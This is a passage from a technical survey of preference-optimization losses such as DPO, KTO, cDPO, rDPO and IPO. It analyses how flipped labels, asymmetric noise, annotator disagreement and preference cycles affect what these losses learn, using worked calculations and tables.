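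Nishimori and colleagues also consider asymmetric noise, in which errors in one direction are more common. Let ε_p be the flip rate when the first response in a pair is truly preferred, ε_n the rate when the second is, and π the share of pairs in which the first is preferred. They argue that asymmetric noise is equivalent to uniform flips at the rate

π ε_p + (1 − π) ε_n

In their example, the better response comes first in 80% of pairs, and those labels are never wrong. Half of the labels on the other 20% are wrong. This amounts to uniform flips at 10%, because the order of the responses is arbitrary. Swapping them reverses both the label and the margin, so the loss stays the same. Liang and colleagues make the same point more briefly.

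Showing each response first half the time evens out the effect of a bias towards a position on the screen. Suppose 30% of people truly prefer response A to response B, and annotators never err when the first response is better but err 40% of the time when the second is. With A shown first half the time, the flip rate averages 20%. A then gets 38% of the labels and remains the minority choice.

The paper's motivating example, however, is an annotator who favours responses from GPT-4 over those from GPT-3, regardless of quality. Suppose A comes from the favoured model and the 40% error rate applies whenever B is truly better. Swapping positions no longer helps, because the bias depends on which model wrote the response. A gets 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 58% of the labels, and every loss discussed here, symmetric or not, would learn the wrong order. The proof averages the flip rate over all pairs, but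 symmetry preserves the order only if the rate is the same for each pair. The equivalence therefore holds when the order of presentation is random and the bias depends only on that order.

A drawback of symmetric losses is that they discard the strength of preferences. DPO's best margin is 0.20 for a 55% preference and 4.60 for a 99% preference, while the pairwise sigmoid's best margin is infinite for both. Liang and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3.4 that the optimal model then assigns a probability of 1 to any preference above 50% and 0 to any below. Loss-neutral KTO behaves the same way, since a response with 55% desirable labels has the lowest expected loss when its reward is as high as possible. Liang and colleagues keep a small DPO term in their own loss partly because its softer probabilities might avoid discrimination against minorities.

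In practice, training ends long before margins become infinite. The average gradient of a symmetric loss is proportional to 2P − 1, so at equal margins it is about ten times as large for a 99% preference as for a 55% one. A short run therefore preserves some information about preference strength, although there is no theorem on how much.

### Why flips cost more when data are limited

With little data, flipped labels can reverse the observed preference as well as weaken it, because the wrong response may get a majority by chance. Suppose a dataset has five similar comparisons, each with a true preference of 0.9. Without flips, the majority of the five labels is wrong 0.9% of the time. With 20% flips, each label favours the right response with probability 0.74, and the majority is wrong 11% of the time. With 25 comparisons and the same flip rate, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time.

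Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse this effect for a model trained for a limited number of steps. They measure the share of new pairs that the trained model ranks wrongly. To make the problem tractable, they assume that the right answer to each prompt is one of two single tokens, and that the model's internal representations of the prompts form two clusters, one for each answer. The parameter γ describes how tight the clusters are. Training changes only the model's last layer.

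For N training pairs, they prove that if the clusters are far enough apart, the error rate stays close to zero as long as ε is below one half by a gap of order

((2 + γ)/γ) × √(log N / N)

More data and tighter clusters shrink this gap, so the model can tolerate more flips. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), so a dataset with 20% flips needs about 2.8 times as many pairs as a clean one, one with 30% flips about 6 times as many, and one with 40% flips 25 times as many. The same factor, 1 − 2ε, shrinks the gradient of a symmetric loss. Wrong labels cancel right ones, which weakens the average signal without reducing the random variation between examples to match. An optimizer such as AdamW can enlarge the smaller gradient, but it enlarges the variation too.

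The theorem covers DPO, IPO (squared loss), SLiC (hinge loss), and any other pairwise loss that slopes downward at a margin of 0 and has bounded curvature for positive margins. The pairwise sigmoid meets both conditions, although Im and Li do not discuss it. In their setting, a symmetric loss therefore needs as many extra pairs as DPO. This fits the calculation above, in which flips shrink both gradients equally at a margin of 0. Any advantage of symmetry has to appear later in training, when margins are larger.

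Im and Li tested the prediction about clusters by fine-tuning all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B on Anthropic's persona datasets, which cover behaviours a model might display. They flipted between 0% and 50% of the labels and averaged ten runs. On "willingness to make acausal trades", where the two clusters are far apart, accuracy held up to higher flip rates than on "desire to remove safety precautions", where they are close together. All three losses showed this pattern. Separation also depends on the model. An instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B separated both datasets more widely than the base model did and was more robust to flips. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B separated them least and was the least robust.

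These answers were at most six tokens long. It is less clear whether representations of long, open-ended responses form such clean clusters, so the results are better evidence of how flip rate and data size interact than of how many flips a chat model can tolerate.

### Unequal weights

For a dataset with one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting λ_U to 1 and λ_D to between 10 and 15. The two losses then add up to λ_D + (λ_U − λ_D)σ(s), which varies with s, so the loss is no longer symmetric.

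Consider a response that is truly undesirable. Its correct labels push its probability down with weight λ_U, and its flipped labels push it up with weight λ_D. On average, the net downward push is proportional to

(1 − ε) λ_U − ε λ_D

This turns negative when ε exceeds λ_U / (λ_D + λ_U). With λ_D = 10 and λ_U = 1, the threshold is 1 in 11, or about 9%. (This derivation is original, though it uses only the published loss.)

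| Undesirable responses with flipped labels | Average push, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 down |
| 5% | 0.45 down |
| 9.1% | 0 |
| 20% | 1.20 up |

In one experiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues removed 90% of the desirable examples and set λ_D to 13.33. They did not add any flips, but this weight lowers the flip rate above which training promotes bad responses to 7%. At 20% flips, training would promote bad responses harder than it would suppress them with clean labels. Good responses are safe in this setting because their correct labels carry the larger weight. If desirable examples are the common kind and λ_U is 10, the risk shifts to good responses, which lose probability once more than 1 in 11 of their labels are wrong.

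The threshold depends on whether the weights are chosen before or after the labels flip. Suppose a clean dataset has 100 desirable and 1,000 undesirable responses, and 20% of all labels flip. The dataset now appears to have 280 desirable and 820 undesirable responses. Applying the same rule to these counts gives a λ_D between 2.9 and 4.4, which puts the threshold between 25% and 19%. Most of these weights are safe at a 20% flip rate, but those near 4.4 are not. The 9% threshold applies when the weights come from cleaner data, as in an experiment that sets λ_D before flipping labels.

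Weights based on the noisy counts can still fail if errors cluster. For example, 3% of a dataset's labels might be wrong overall, while users approve 15% of confident, false answers. If a developer sets λ_D = 10 based on the counts, training raises the probability of those false answers, even though 85% of their labels are correct. Training with equal weights would lower that probability.

### Flip rates that vary between examples

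Under a symmetric loss, flipping an example's label with probability ε_x multiplies its average gradient by 1 − 2ε_x. A 5% flip rate leaves 90% of the gradient, and a 40% rate leaves 20%. Above 50%, the average gradient reverses. If the rates differ between examples, the noise reweights the dataset, and the best model for the noisy labels may not be the best one for the clean labels.

*Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* shows that the guarantee still holds when flip rates vary across examples, provided they all stay below 50% and some model achieves zero loss on the clean data. Varying flip rates effectively reweight the examples, but a model with zero loss on every example is optimal under any weighting. Without such a model, Ghosh and colleagues give only an upper limit. For binary labels, the model trained on noisy data has a clean loss of at most ρ/(1 − 2ε_max), where ρ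 is the lowest possible clean loss and ε_max is the highest flip rate. With ρ = 0.05 and ε_max = 0.4, the limit is 0.25, five times the lowest possible loss. When annotators sincerely disagree, no model can satisfy both sides, so preference data cannot meet the zero-loss condition.

The order can be wrong even when every flip rate is below 50%. Suppose the shorter response is better in 60% of pairs, but the model has not learned to distinguish the prompts in these pairs from the others, so it can only make its responses shorter or longer overall. Annotators tend to assume that longer means better, so they mislabel 35% of the pairs where the shorter response is better and 5% of the others. The net share of labels favouring short responses is 0.6 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.18 from the first group, and the net share favouring long ones is 0.4 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.36 from the second. The model therefore learns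 to write longer responses, which is wrong for most pairs. A model that could distinguish the two kinds of prompt would learn the right preference for each.

Some noise that varies between examples does less harm. Im and Li also study labels that become less reliable as the true rewards of the two responses get closer, and find nearly the same guarantee as for uniform flips at an equivalent rate. They suggest that if each example has its own flip rate, their theorem holds with the average rate. That is plausible if the rates are unrelated to the examples' content, but in the length example the model still learns the wrong habit even though the average flip rate is only 23%. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover noise that varies with the example.

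### Flipped pairs and flipped binary labels

A "20% flip rate" means different things for preference pairs and binary labels. If an experimenter flips 20% of preference pairs and then splits them for KTO, both labels are wrong in 20% of pairs and both are right in the rest. If the experimenter splits the pairs first and flips each binary label independently with 20% probability, both labels are wrong in 4% of pairs, one is wrong in 32%, and both are right in 64% (an original calculation).

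| | Pairs flipped, then split | Binary labels flipped independently |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels right | 80% | 64% |
| One label wrong | 0% | 32% |
| Both labels wrong | 20% | 4% |
| Share of all binary labels that are wrong | 20% | 20% |

When one label in a pair is wrong, both responses are labelled desirable or both undesirable. Such a pair pushes the two probabilities in the same direction and gives no information about which response is better. The labels favour the worse response in only 4% of pairs, compared with 20% when whole pairs flip.

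Flipping 20% of whole pairs has the same average effect on loss-neutral KTO as flipping 20% of single labels independently. The share of pairs with both labels correct, minus the share with both wrong, is 80% − 20% = 60% for whole-pair flips and 64% − 4% = 60% for independent flips. But at the start of training, when all examples have equal weight, independent flips produce half as much variance in how far a pair's two responses move apart, because two independent errors partly average out. An experiment that flips whole pairs for DPO and single labels for KTO, both at 20%, therefore gives KTO the easier task.

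## Disagreement and cycles in theory

When labels are flipped at random, there is still a right answer for training to recover, but when people sincerely disagree, there may not be one. A model trained on their labels can follow the majority, mix the two views or stay unchanged. The theoretical argument that KTO handles such contradictions better than DPO rests on Theorem 4.3 of the KTO paper, and the theorem's claim about KTO has changed twice.

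### Three versions of Theorem 4.3

The first version, from February 2024, concerns two people with opposite preferences over the same two responses. In the worst case, the optimal DPO model leaves both worse off, whereas KTO with default settings does not change the model.

*Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, conference version, July 2024) considers a dataset instead of two people. A share p > 0.5 of the labels favours response y_a, and the rest favour y_b. If the reference model favours y_b strongly enough, the optimal DPO model is more likely to produce y_b, the minority's choice. The optimal KTO model always produces y_a. The current revision keeps the DPO result but makes a weaker claim about KTO.

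| Version | DPO | KTO, λ_D = λ_U |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | The optimum can leave both people worse off | No change |
| July 2024 | The optimum can favour the minority response | The optimum always gives the majority response |
| Current revision | The optimum can favour the minority response | An update favours the majority response |

The first and later claims about KTO look contradictory, but they apply to different splits. With s = β(r − z0) for each response, the proof reduces KTO's loss per comparison to

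λ − λ(2p − 1) [ σ(s_a) − σ(s_b) ]

When two people disagree, p is 0.5, so the second term vanishes and the loss is the same for every model. The later versions assume that p is above 0.5.

DPO also leaves the model unchanged on a tie. The slope of its average loss is σ(m) − p, which is zero at the start of training, when m is 0 and p is 0.5. A DPO model can still minimize the loss while leaving both people worse off, because the loss constrains only the difference between the two rewards. For example, m stays at 0 if both responses become less likely by the same factor and a third response that nobody wants gains the lost probability. But the two labels do not push training toward that outcome, so the first version compares a bad outcome that DPO's loss permits with what KTO's training actually does.

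DPO and KTO have one real difference on ties. If other examples in the dataset drive the two responses apart, DPO pulls the margin back towards 0. KTO's loss is flat, so the other examples determine the margin.

The latest change to the proof concerns the reference point, z0. The July 2024 version shows that the loss falls as y_a's reward rises and as y_b's reward falls, and concludes that the best model produces only y_a. That conclusion follows only if z0 stays fixed while the model changes, but z0 is meant to measure how far the model has moved. The revised proof states this condition and derives only the direction of an update.

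### When the minority response stays ahead under DPO

DPO's average loss on the pair is lowest when σ(m) = p. Written in terms of the model's probabilities, this becomes

π(y_a) / π(y_b) = [ p / (1 − p) ]^(1/β) × π_ref(y_a) / π_ref(y_b)

With a 60:40 split and β = 0.1, the first factor is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. The minority response therefore remains more likely only if the reference model gave it more than 58 times the probability of the majority response. If that ratio was 100 to 1 and these are the only two responses, the probability of the majority response rises from 1% to 37%, so it is still less likely than the minority response.

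The threshold depends heavily on the size of the majority and β. This table shows how strongly the reference model must favour the minority response for that response to stay ahead.

| Majority | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 7 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 60% | 58 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |
| 70% | 4,800 to 1 | 5.4 to 1 |
| 80% | 1 million to 1 | 16 to 1 |

Differences in length can easily produce ratios this large. If each token has a probability of about one half, six extra tokens make a response 64 times less likely. In the egg example, the reference model would probably favour "About ten minutes." over the detailed response A by far more than 58 to 1. So the theorem's "worst case" could be quite common when the minority prefers the shorter response. It may matter less in practice, though, because the probability of a single exact text is a poor guide to what users will get. There are many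 ways to write a detailed answer, and training on one of them probably makes the others more likely too.

The pull towards the reference model, which β controls, keeps the minority response ahead. As with flipped pairs, DPO's implicit reward is still higher for the majority's choice, here by log(1.5)/0.1, or about 4.1. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes the same distinction for reward learning in general: how much more often a model gives a response depends on both the votes and the model's starting probabilities.

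### Where training stops

The current theorem compares DPO's optimum with KTO's update. Comparing the updates of both losses leads to a different conclusion, because DPO's first update also favours the majority. The slope of DPO's loss at a margin of 0 is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so training raises the margin.

The table shows an original calculation for a 60:40 pair as the margin grows. A positive number means a push towards the majority response. The second column gives the change in the odds of the majority response at β = 0.1. The KTO values are calculated assuming that z0 is 0 and that the two rewards move apart by equal amounts.

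| Margin m | Odds multiplied by | DPO push | KTO push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| 0.2 | 7 | 0.05 | 0.050 |
| 0.41 | 58 | 0 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 22,000 | −0.13 | 0.047 |
| 2 | 490 million | −0.28 | 0.039 |

DPO stops increasing the margin when its predicted preference matches the observed 60%, and reduces the margin if it goes further. KTO keeps increasing the margin, though more and more weakly. In the 100-to-1 example, the majority response needs a margin of 0.46 to overtake the other. DPO stops at 0.41, while KTO would pass 0.46 if training lasted long enough. If training ends before the margin reaches 0.4, both losses will have moved the model towards the majority preference.

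This difference comes from the shape of the curve. The pairwise sigmoid loss also has no stopping point, but BCO's curve is logarithmic, so it stops when the predicted chance of a desirable label matches the observed 60%.

DPO stops at the observed split, but how often the model gives the majority response also depends on β and the reference model. If the reference model was equally likely to give either response, the trained model gives the majority response 60% of the time only at β = 1. At β = 0.1, it does so 98% of the time. DPO at a typical setting is therefore nearly as majoritarian as KTO, unless the reference model favors the minority response.

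KTO's result also depends on equal weights. With the 4:3 weighting that worked best on some datasets, KTO lowers the minority response only if the majority is larger than 4/7 (about 57%). On a 55:45 split, it raises both responses, though it pushes the majority's choice up more strongly.

### Is the minority wrong?

If a 60:40 split comes from random flips of a unanimous preference, following the majority is clearly right. Suppose instead that 60% of users want the detailed egg answer and 40% want the short one. The labels are identical, but each now accurately records a user's preference. A model that always gives the detailed answer suits 60% of users, while one that answers in proportion to the votes suits 52% on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Following the majority therefore does better overall, but the minority never gets the answer it prefers, which proportional answering would provide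 40% of the time.

Ethayarajh and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They write that KTO with equal weights resolves contradictions by taking the majority's choice, which "does not comport with many theories of fairness". Their example is John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how they treat the worst-off. They also warn that people's preferences may grow more alike if they all use models trained this way, and that the annotators in common datasets do not represent the wider population. But they expect thumbs-up data to make it easier to collect feedback from under-represented groups and to train different models for different users.

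Training a separate model for each group would avoid choosing between the majority and minority views, but the developer would need to know who holds which view. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise comparisons alone cannot reveal hidden annotator types, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. Switching between DPO and KTO cannot supply the missing information because both start from the same votes.

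Ethayarajh and colleagues nevertheless use the theorem to explain why KTO matched or beat DPO in their experiments. They argue that public datasets contain feedback from many people who probably contradict each other, but they did not measure how often the labels conflict. The theorem also assumes conflicting labels on the same pair of responses. When each pair has only one label, conflicts can arise only between similar pairs, and the outcome depends on how the model generalizes, which the theorem does not address.

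### Working through a cycle

Theorem 4.3 covers only two responses, so a cycle needs a separate calculation. In the balanced cycle of egg responses described earlier, each step has a two-thirds majority, and every response wins half of its comparisons if annotators compare each pair equally often. Neither loss then moves the model on average. Under DPO, the push that A gets from beating B cancels the push from losing to C, and the same is true of B and C. Under KTO, the desirable and undesirable labels on each response cancel out.

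Suppose instead that the cycle is lopsided, so that 90% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A, again with equal numbers of comparisons. A wins 65% of its comparisons, C 50% and B 35%. When each comparison is split into a desirable and an undesirable label, these are also the shares of desirable labels, so KTO pushes A up and B down, while the labels on C cancel out. DPO fits three rewards to the votes, and the best fit puts C 0.42 below A and B 0.42 below C. These rewards imply that about 70% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 60% prefer C to B, which reverses two of the three majorities in the data (an original calculation).

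| Preference | In the data | DPO's best fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 70% |
| B over C | 60% | 40% |
| C over A | 60% | 40% |

Both losses rank the responses A, C, B. No ranking can agree with all three majorities, but this one contradicts two of them. The ranking A, B, C would contradict only one, the 60% majority that prefers C to A.

These percentages also differ from those of the balanced cycle because consistent annotators alone could not produce them. Anyone who ranks the responses from best to worst agrees with at most two of the three steps, so the percentages from consistent annotators can add up to at most 200%, and these add up to 210%. If every annotator judged all three pairs, at least a tenth of them must have given cyclic answers themselves. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* explains that this can happen when a different attribute dominates each comparison. Someone might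 choose A over B for its detail, B over C for its brevity, and C over A because it mentions altitude.

Cyclic answers don't prove that preferences are cyclic. Economists often test for cyclic preferences with weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that if people choose x over y and y over z at least half the time each, they also choose x over z at least half the time. The lopsided cycle fails this test. But Fosgerau and Rehbeck (2023), in *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability*, prove that for choices from a given set of options, a broad class of intransitive preferences produces the same behaviour as a transitive model with some randomness. They conclude that telling the two apart takes other evidence, such as decision times or brain imaging.

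### Counting wins

The order A, C, B ranks the responses by number of wins, a scoring method known as the Borda count. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that Bradley-Terry reward learning ranks responses by their Borda count when some influence on the labels, such as who the annotator was, is missing from the data. It defines the count as the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* traces the underlying mathematical identity to Ernst Zermelo. DPO fits the same Bradley-Terry model, so the result also holds for its implicit rewards if the model can fit each response freely.

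This is because, at the optimum, the fitted model predicts the same number of wins for each response as there are in the data. In the lopsided cycle, for example, A's two win rates add up to 1.3 in both the data (0.9 + 0.4) and the fit (0.7 + 0.6). When every pair gets the same number of comparisons, a response with a higher reward has more predicted wins, so ranking the responses by reward gives the same order as ranking them by wins in the data.

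Ranking responses by total wins can contradict the majority preference even when there is no cycle. Suppose 60% of annotators rank the responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats B and C with 60% of the vote each time, but everyone prefers B to C, so B wins 70% of its comparisons overall and A wins only 60%. DPO gives B the higher reward, and its best fit puts the chance of preferring A to B at 42%. KTO initially pushes B up twice as strongly as A. Theorem 4.3's guarantee for the majority response therefore does not hold for more than two responses.

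Only the pairwise sigmoid loss has the majority order, A, B, C, as its optimum here, because it combines a bounded curve with data that records who beat whom. (This comparison is an original calculation too.)

### When some pairs get more comparisons

When some responses are compared more often than others, ranking by number of wins and ranking by share of wins can give different results. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) uses the number of wins as its Borda score, which favours responses that annotators see often. KTO depends on the share of wins, since it raises a response's probability when more than half of its labels are desirable. However, a response's share of wins depends on which responses it was compared with.

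Suppose four responses, A, B, C and D, have true rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1, so people prefer each to the next 73% of the time. The dataset contains 100 comparisons of A with B, 100 of C with D, and only 10 of B with C.

| Response | True reward | Share of comparisons won | Effect of KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 73% | Up |
| B | 1 | 31% | Down |
| C | 0 | 69% | Up |
| D | −1 | 27% | Down |

In this example, KTO promotes C and suppresses B, although nearly three quarters of people prefer B to C and no label is noisy or cyclic. B was mostly compared with a strong alternative and C with a weak one, and splitting the pairs removed that information.

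DPO's optimum recovers the true rewards, but its first update has the same error as KTO's because at a margin of 0 it too depends only on wins and losses. Later in training, as the margins for A over B and C over D approach their correct values, the net gradient from those 200 comparisons approaches zero, and the ten comparisons of B with C can restore the correct order. Because there are only ten, a few wrong labels among them could prevent the correction.

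Changing the shape of KTO's loss curve would not correct its ranking. BCO, which also uses binary labels, ranks C above B too, while the pairwise sigmoid loss has the correct order at its optimum. In this example, the form of the data matters, and pairs work better than binary labels.

A dataset with only two responses per prompt avoids the problem within each prompt, but it can still appear across prompts. If a developer always compares one model's responses with those of a stronger model, most of the weaker model's responses become undesirable examples, including good ones, and KTO may learn to avoid whatever style they share.

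In a cycle, comparing some pairs more often than others affects both losses. If annotators compare C with A four times as often as each of the other two pairs in the lopsided cycle, C's win rate rises to 56% and A's falls to 50%. Both losses then rank C first, even though the annotators' preferences haven't changed.

### Models that can represent a cycle

Changing the loss curve cannot help with cycles because, as Liu and colleagues showed, no single reward per response can represent one. A general preference model instead takes two responses together and predicts the chance that people prefer the first, so it can represent all three steps of a cycle. It does not by itself determine which response a language model should give, since each response in the cycle loses to another. Nash learning from human feedback, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* credits to Munos and colleagues, addresses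 this by treating alignment as a game in which two players each submit a response and the one people prefer wins. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a mixture of responses that no rival strategy can beat more than half the time.

In the equilibrium for the lopsided cycle, C appears two thirds of the time and A and B one sixth each. C does well because it beats A and loses only narrowly to B. A's large margin over B matters little because B seldom appears. The next table compares this solution with the optima of DPO and KTO (an original calculation). It assumes that the listed responses are the only ones, the reference model gives each equally often, β is 0.1 and z0 stays at 0. The last column leaves out any pull towards the reference model.

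| Votes | DPO | KTO | Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60:40, two responses | Majority response 98% | Majority response 100% | Majority response 100% |
| Balanced cycle | A, B, C equally | No change from A, B, C equally | A, B, C equally |
| Lopsided cycle | A 98%, C 2% | A 100% | C 67%, A 17%, B 17% |
| A beats each rival, B has most wins | B 95%, A 5% | B 67%, A 33% | A 100% |

In the last row, KTO is the least extreme of the three. With more than two responses, it can divide the probability among all those that win most of their comparisons, so the July 2024 claim that it puts all the probability on a single response does not extend to this case.

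The equilibrium protects minority preferences no better than KTO does. When 60% of annotators prefer one of two responses, the equilibrium always chooses that response, because the other loses to it 60% of the time. Finding the equilibrium also requires knowing which response beat which, and splitting the pairs for KTO discards that information.

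## Pairwise losses corrected for noise

Developers who already have preference pairs can keep them and change the loss. The simplest corrections treat every pair alike, assuming that each label is equally likely to be flipped. Later methods try to identify the mislabeled pairs.

### Conservative DPO

In a 2023 note, Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's creators, proposed conservative DPO (cDPO), which applies label smoothing to preference pairs. Label smoothing is an older technique for classifiers that replaces a certain label with a nearly certain one. If ε is the share of labels that the developer expects to be wrong, cDPO counts each pair as 1 − ε of a vote for the chosen response and ε of a vote for the rejected one. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, write the loss on a pair as

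L_cDPO = −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

The slope of the cDPO loss with respect to the margin m is σ(m) − (1 − ε). Training raises the margin while the slope is negative and stops when σ(m) = 1 − ε, at a margin of log[(1 − ε)/ε], which is about 2.2 for ε = 0.1 and 1.4 for ε = 0.2. If the margin goes higher, cDPO lowers it. Plain DPO has no stopping point on a pair with a single label, although its gradient shrinks as the margin grows.

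cDPO limits the model's confidence but does not undo flipped labels, although *Would I Lie To You?* (2024) describes it as designed to be more robust to noisy labels. Suppose everyone prefers response A to B, and 20% of the labels have flipped. With enough data, plain DPO learns a probability of 0.80 that people prefer A. With ε = 0.2, cDPO counts each correct label as 0.8 of a vote for A and each flipped label as 0.2 of one. The learned probability is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which is further than 0.80 from the true value of 1. Smoothing has the same average effect as flipping each label with probability ε, on top of the flips already in the data.

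According to Liang and colleagues, cDPO is noise-tolerant only at ε = 0.5. At that setting, swapping the two responses leaves the loss unchanged, so the labels have no effect, whether flipped or not, and the best margin is 0 for every pair.

Smoothing can still limit the damage from a single wrong label. If each pair has only one label and the model is flexible enough to fit them all, DPO pushes a flipped pair's margin towards infinity in the wrong direction, whereas cDPO with ε = 0.1 stops at 2.2. Smoothing also makes sense when the uncertainty comes from annotators' votes. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) calls cDPO the most representative method for soft labels, which record a degree of preference instead of a single winner. If seven of ten annotators chose A, setting ε to 0.3 for that pair gives the same average loss as DPO on the ten separate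 votes.

### Robust DPO

Chowdhury and colleagues remove the effect of flips on average by subtracting the loss for the reversed label instead of adding it. Writing ℓ(m) for the DPO loss −log σ(m), their robust DPO (rDPO) is

L_rDPO = [ (1 − ε) ℓ(m) − ε ℓ(−m) ] / (1 − 2ε)

To see why this works, let m be the margin of the truly better response over the other one. A correct label gives the loss above, and a flipped label gives the same expression with m and −m exchanged. Averaging the two numerators cancels the ℓ(−m) terms:

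(1 − ε) [ (1 − ε) ℓ(m) − ε ℓ(−m) ] + ε [ (1 − ε) ℓ(−m) − ε ℓ(m) ] = (1 − 2ε) ℓ(m)

Dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves ℓ(m), the DPO loss on the clean label. The same correction works for other pairwise losses. It changes a symmetric loss only by a scale factor and a constant, which also shows that we can train with a symmetric loss without knowing the noise rate.

The slope of ℓ(m) is σ(m) − 1 and that of ℓ(−m) is σ(m), so the slope of the rDPO loss is

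σ(m) − (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε)

The fraction is above 1 (1.125 at ε = 0.1, 1.33 at ε = 0.2 and 3 at ε = 0.4) and σ(m) is always below 1, so the slope never reaches zero. Training keeps raising the margin however large it is. As the margin grows, the size of the slope falls toward ε/(1 − 2ε), so the loss has no lower bound.

The cancellation depends on this permanent push. With ε = 0.2 and a margin of 4, each correct label pushes the margin up with a weight of 0.35, and each flipped label pushes it down with a weight of 1.32. Correct labels are four times as common, so the net push averages 0.018 per label, exactly DPO's weight on a clean pair. But each flipped label has more influence than under DPO, where its weight would be 0.98, so the method relies on correct labels to outweigh it.

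When each pair has only one label, that can happen only between different pairs, through the parameters they share. A model flexible enough to fit every pair separately could lower the rDPO loss forever by raising every margin, including those of the flipped pairs. If a pair has many labels, and a share q of them favours one response, the best margin satisfies

σ(m) = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε)

This formula exactly inverts the effect of uniform flips, but it gives a finite margin only if q is between ε and 1 − ε. The table applies it to a true preference of 90% with 20% of labels flipped, so 74% of the labels favour the better response (an original calculation).

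| Assumed noise rate ε | Probability learned by cDPO | Probability learned by rDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | No finite optimum |

Underestimating the noise leaves some of the distortion, while overestimating it can make the margin grow without bound. According to Hugging Face's documentation, the TRL library's "label_smoothing" argument sets the assumed noise rate for both methods, even though raising it moves their results in opposite directions.

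Chowdhury and colleagues treat the flip rate as known in their theory and tune it by cross-validation in practice. Cross-validation can work even if the validation labels contain flips too. If a share η of them have flipped at random, a model's measured accuracy is η + (1 − 2η) times its true accuracy, so the better model still scores higher on average. But the differences between models shrink. At 20% flips, a true gap of two percentage points becomes 1.2, so choosing ε reliably takes a larger validation set.

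The guarantee for rDPO covers log-linear models, which score responses with a linear function of fixed features, such as a network in which only the last layer is trained. With n pairs and d parameters, the error in the learned parameters is at most of order √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε). If the data cover the features well, the shortfall in average reward shrinks at the same rate. rDPO therefore needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs to match DPO on clean data. Im and Li derive the same factor for uncorrected losses, so the guarantee does not show that the correction saves data. For general neural networks, the bound also contains a term that does not vanish as the dataset grows.

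### IPO and its target margin

Identity preference optimization (IPO) does not need a noise rate and does not assume the Bradley-Terry model. It replaces the logarithm with a squared error. In the notation used here, the loss on a pair is

L_IPO = [ m/β − 1/(2β) ]² = (m − 1/2)² / β²

The target margin is therefore 1/2 for every pair. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by e⁵, or about 148, and no further. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that a single target strengthens the training signal on hard pairs, whose true margin is below 1/2, and weakens it on easy ones. This weighting is unhelpful if labelling errors are most common on close comparisons.

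With many labels per pair, IPO's best margin is simply q − 1/2, where q is again the share of labels favouring the response. Uniform flips at rate η multiply every such margin by 1 − 2η. At 20% flips, for example, the margin for a unanimous preference falls from 0.5 to 0.3. Liang and colleagues require flips to leave the optimum unchanged, so IPO is not noise-tolerant by their standard. But the shrinkage is the same for all pairs, whereas flips shrink DPO's large margins more than its small ones. For a log-linear model, this is true even if the model cannot fit every pair separately: flips shorten IPO's best move away from the reference model without changing its direction. DPO's logistic loss has no such property. (This follows from the standard algebra of least squares.)

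IPO's finite target limits the margin that a mislabelled pair ends up with, but not the gradient. Once the model has fitted a flipped pair, its margin is 1/2 in the wrong direction, while under DPO the margin would keep growing. *Online Self-Preferring Language Models* (2024) shows that IPO's gradient is proportional to the distance between the current margin and the target, so the more strongly the model's preference contradicts a label, the larger the gradient.

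The next table gives each pair's weight as a multiple of its weight at a margin of 0, with ε = 0.1 for cDPO and rDPO. A negative number means the loss lowers the margin.

| Loss | m = −4 | m = −1 | m = 0 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.04 |
| cDPO | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1 | −0.2 |
| rDPO | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| IPO | 9.0 | 3.0 | 1 | −7.0 |

DPO never gives a pair more than twice its initial weight, but IPO's weights are unbounded. IPO's target provides some indirect protection. If training has brought correctly labelled pairs to a margin near 1/2, a flipped pair of the same kind will have a margin near −1/2, where its weight is only twice the initial one. The risk comes from pairs on which the model overshoots the target, because flipped labels on those pairs get larger weights.

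This can depend on the implementation. Hugging Face's documentation describes a version of IPO that averages log-probabilities over the tokens of a response, whereas DPO sums them. With β = 0.1, the average gap per token must then reach 5 to meet the target, so two 100-token responses need a total gap of 500 instead of 5, which few runs are likely to approach. If the average gap stays between −0.5 and 0.5, its distance from the target varies only between 4.5 and 5.5, so all pairs keep nearly equal weight and the loss is almost linear. It then behaves much like van Rooyen and colleagues' unhinged loss, which is symmetric. Because the model never gets near the target, any robustness in such a run would come from the nearly constant gradient.

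At a margin of 0, cDPO, rDPO and IPO each give every pair the same weight, as DPO does. Their first updates therefore all point in the same direction and differ only in size. Optimizers such as AdamW largely remove that difference, so the corrections matter only once margins have grown.
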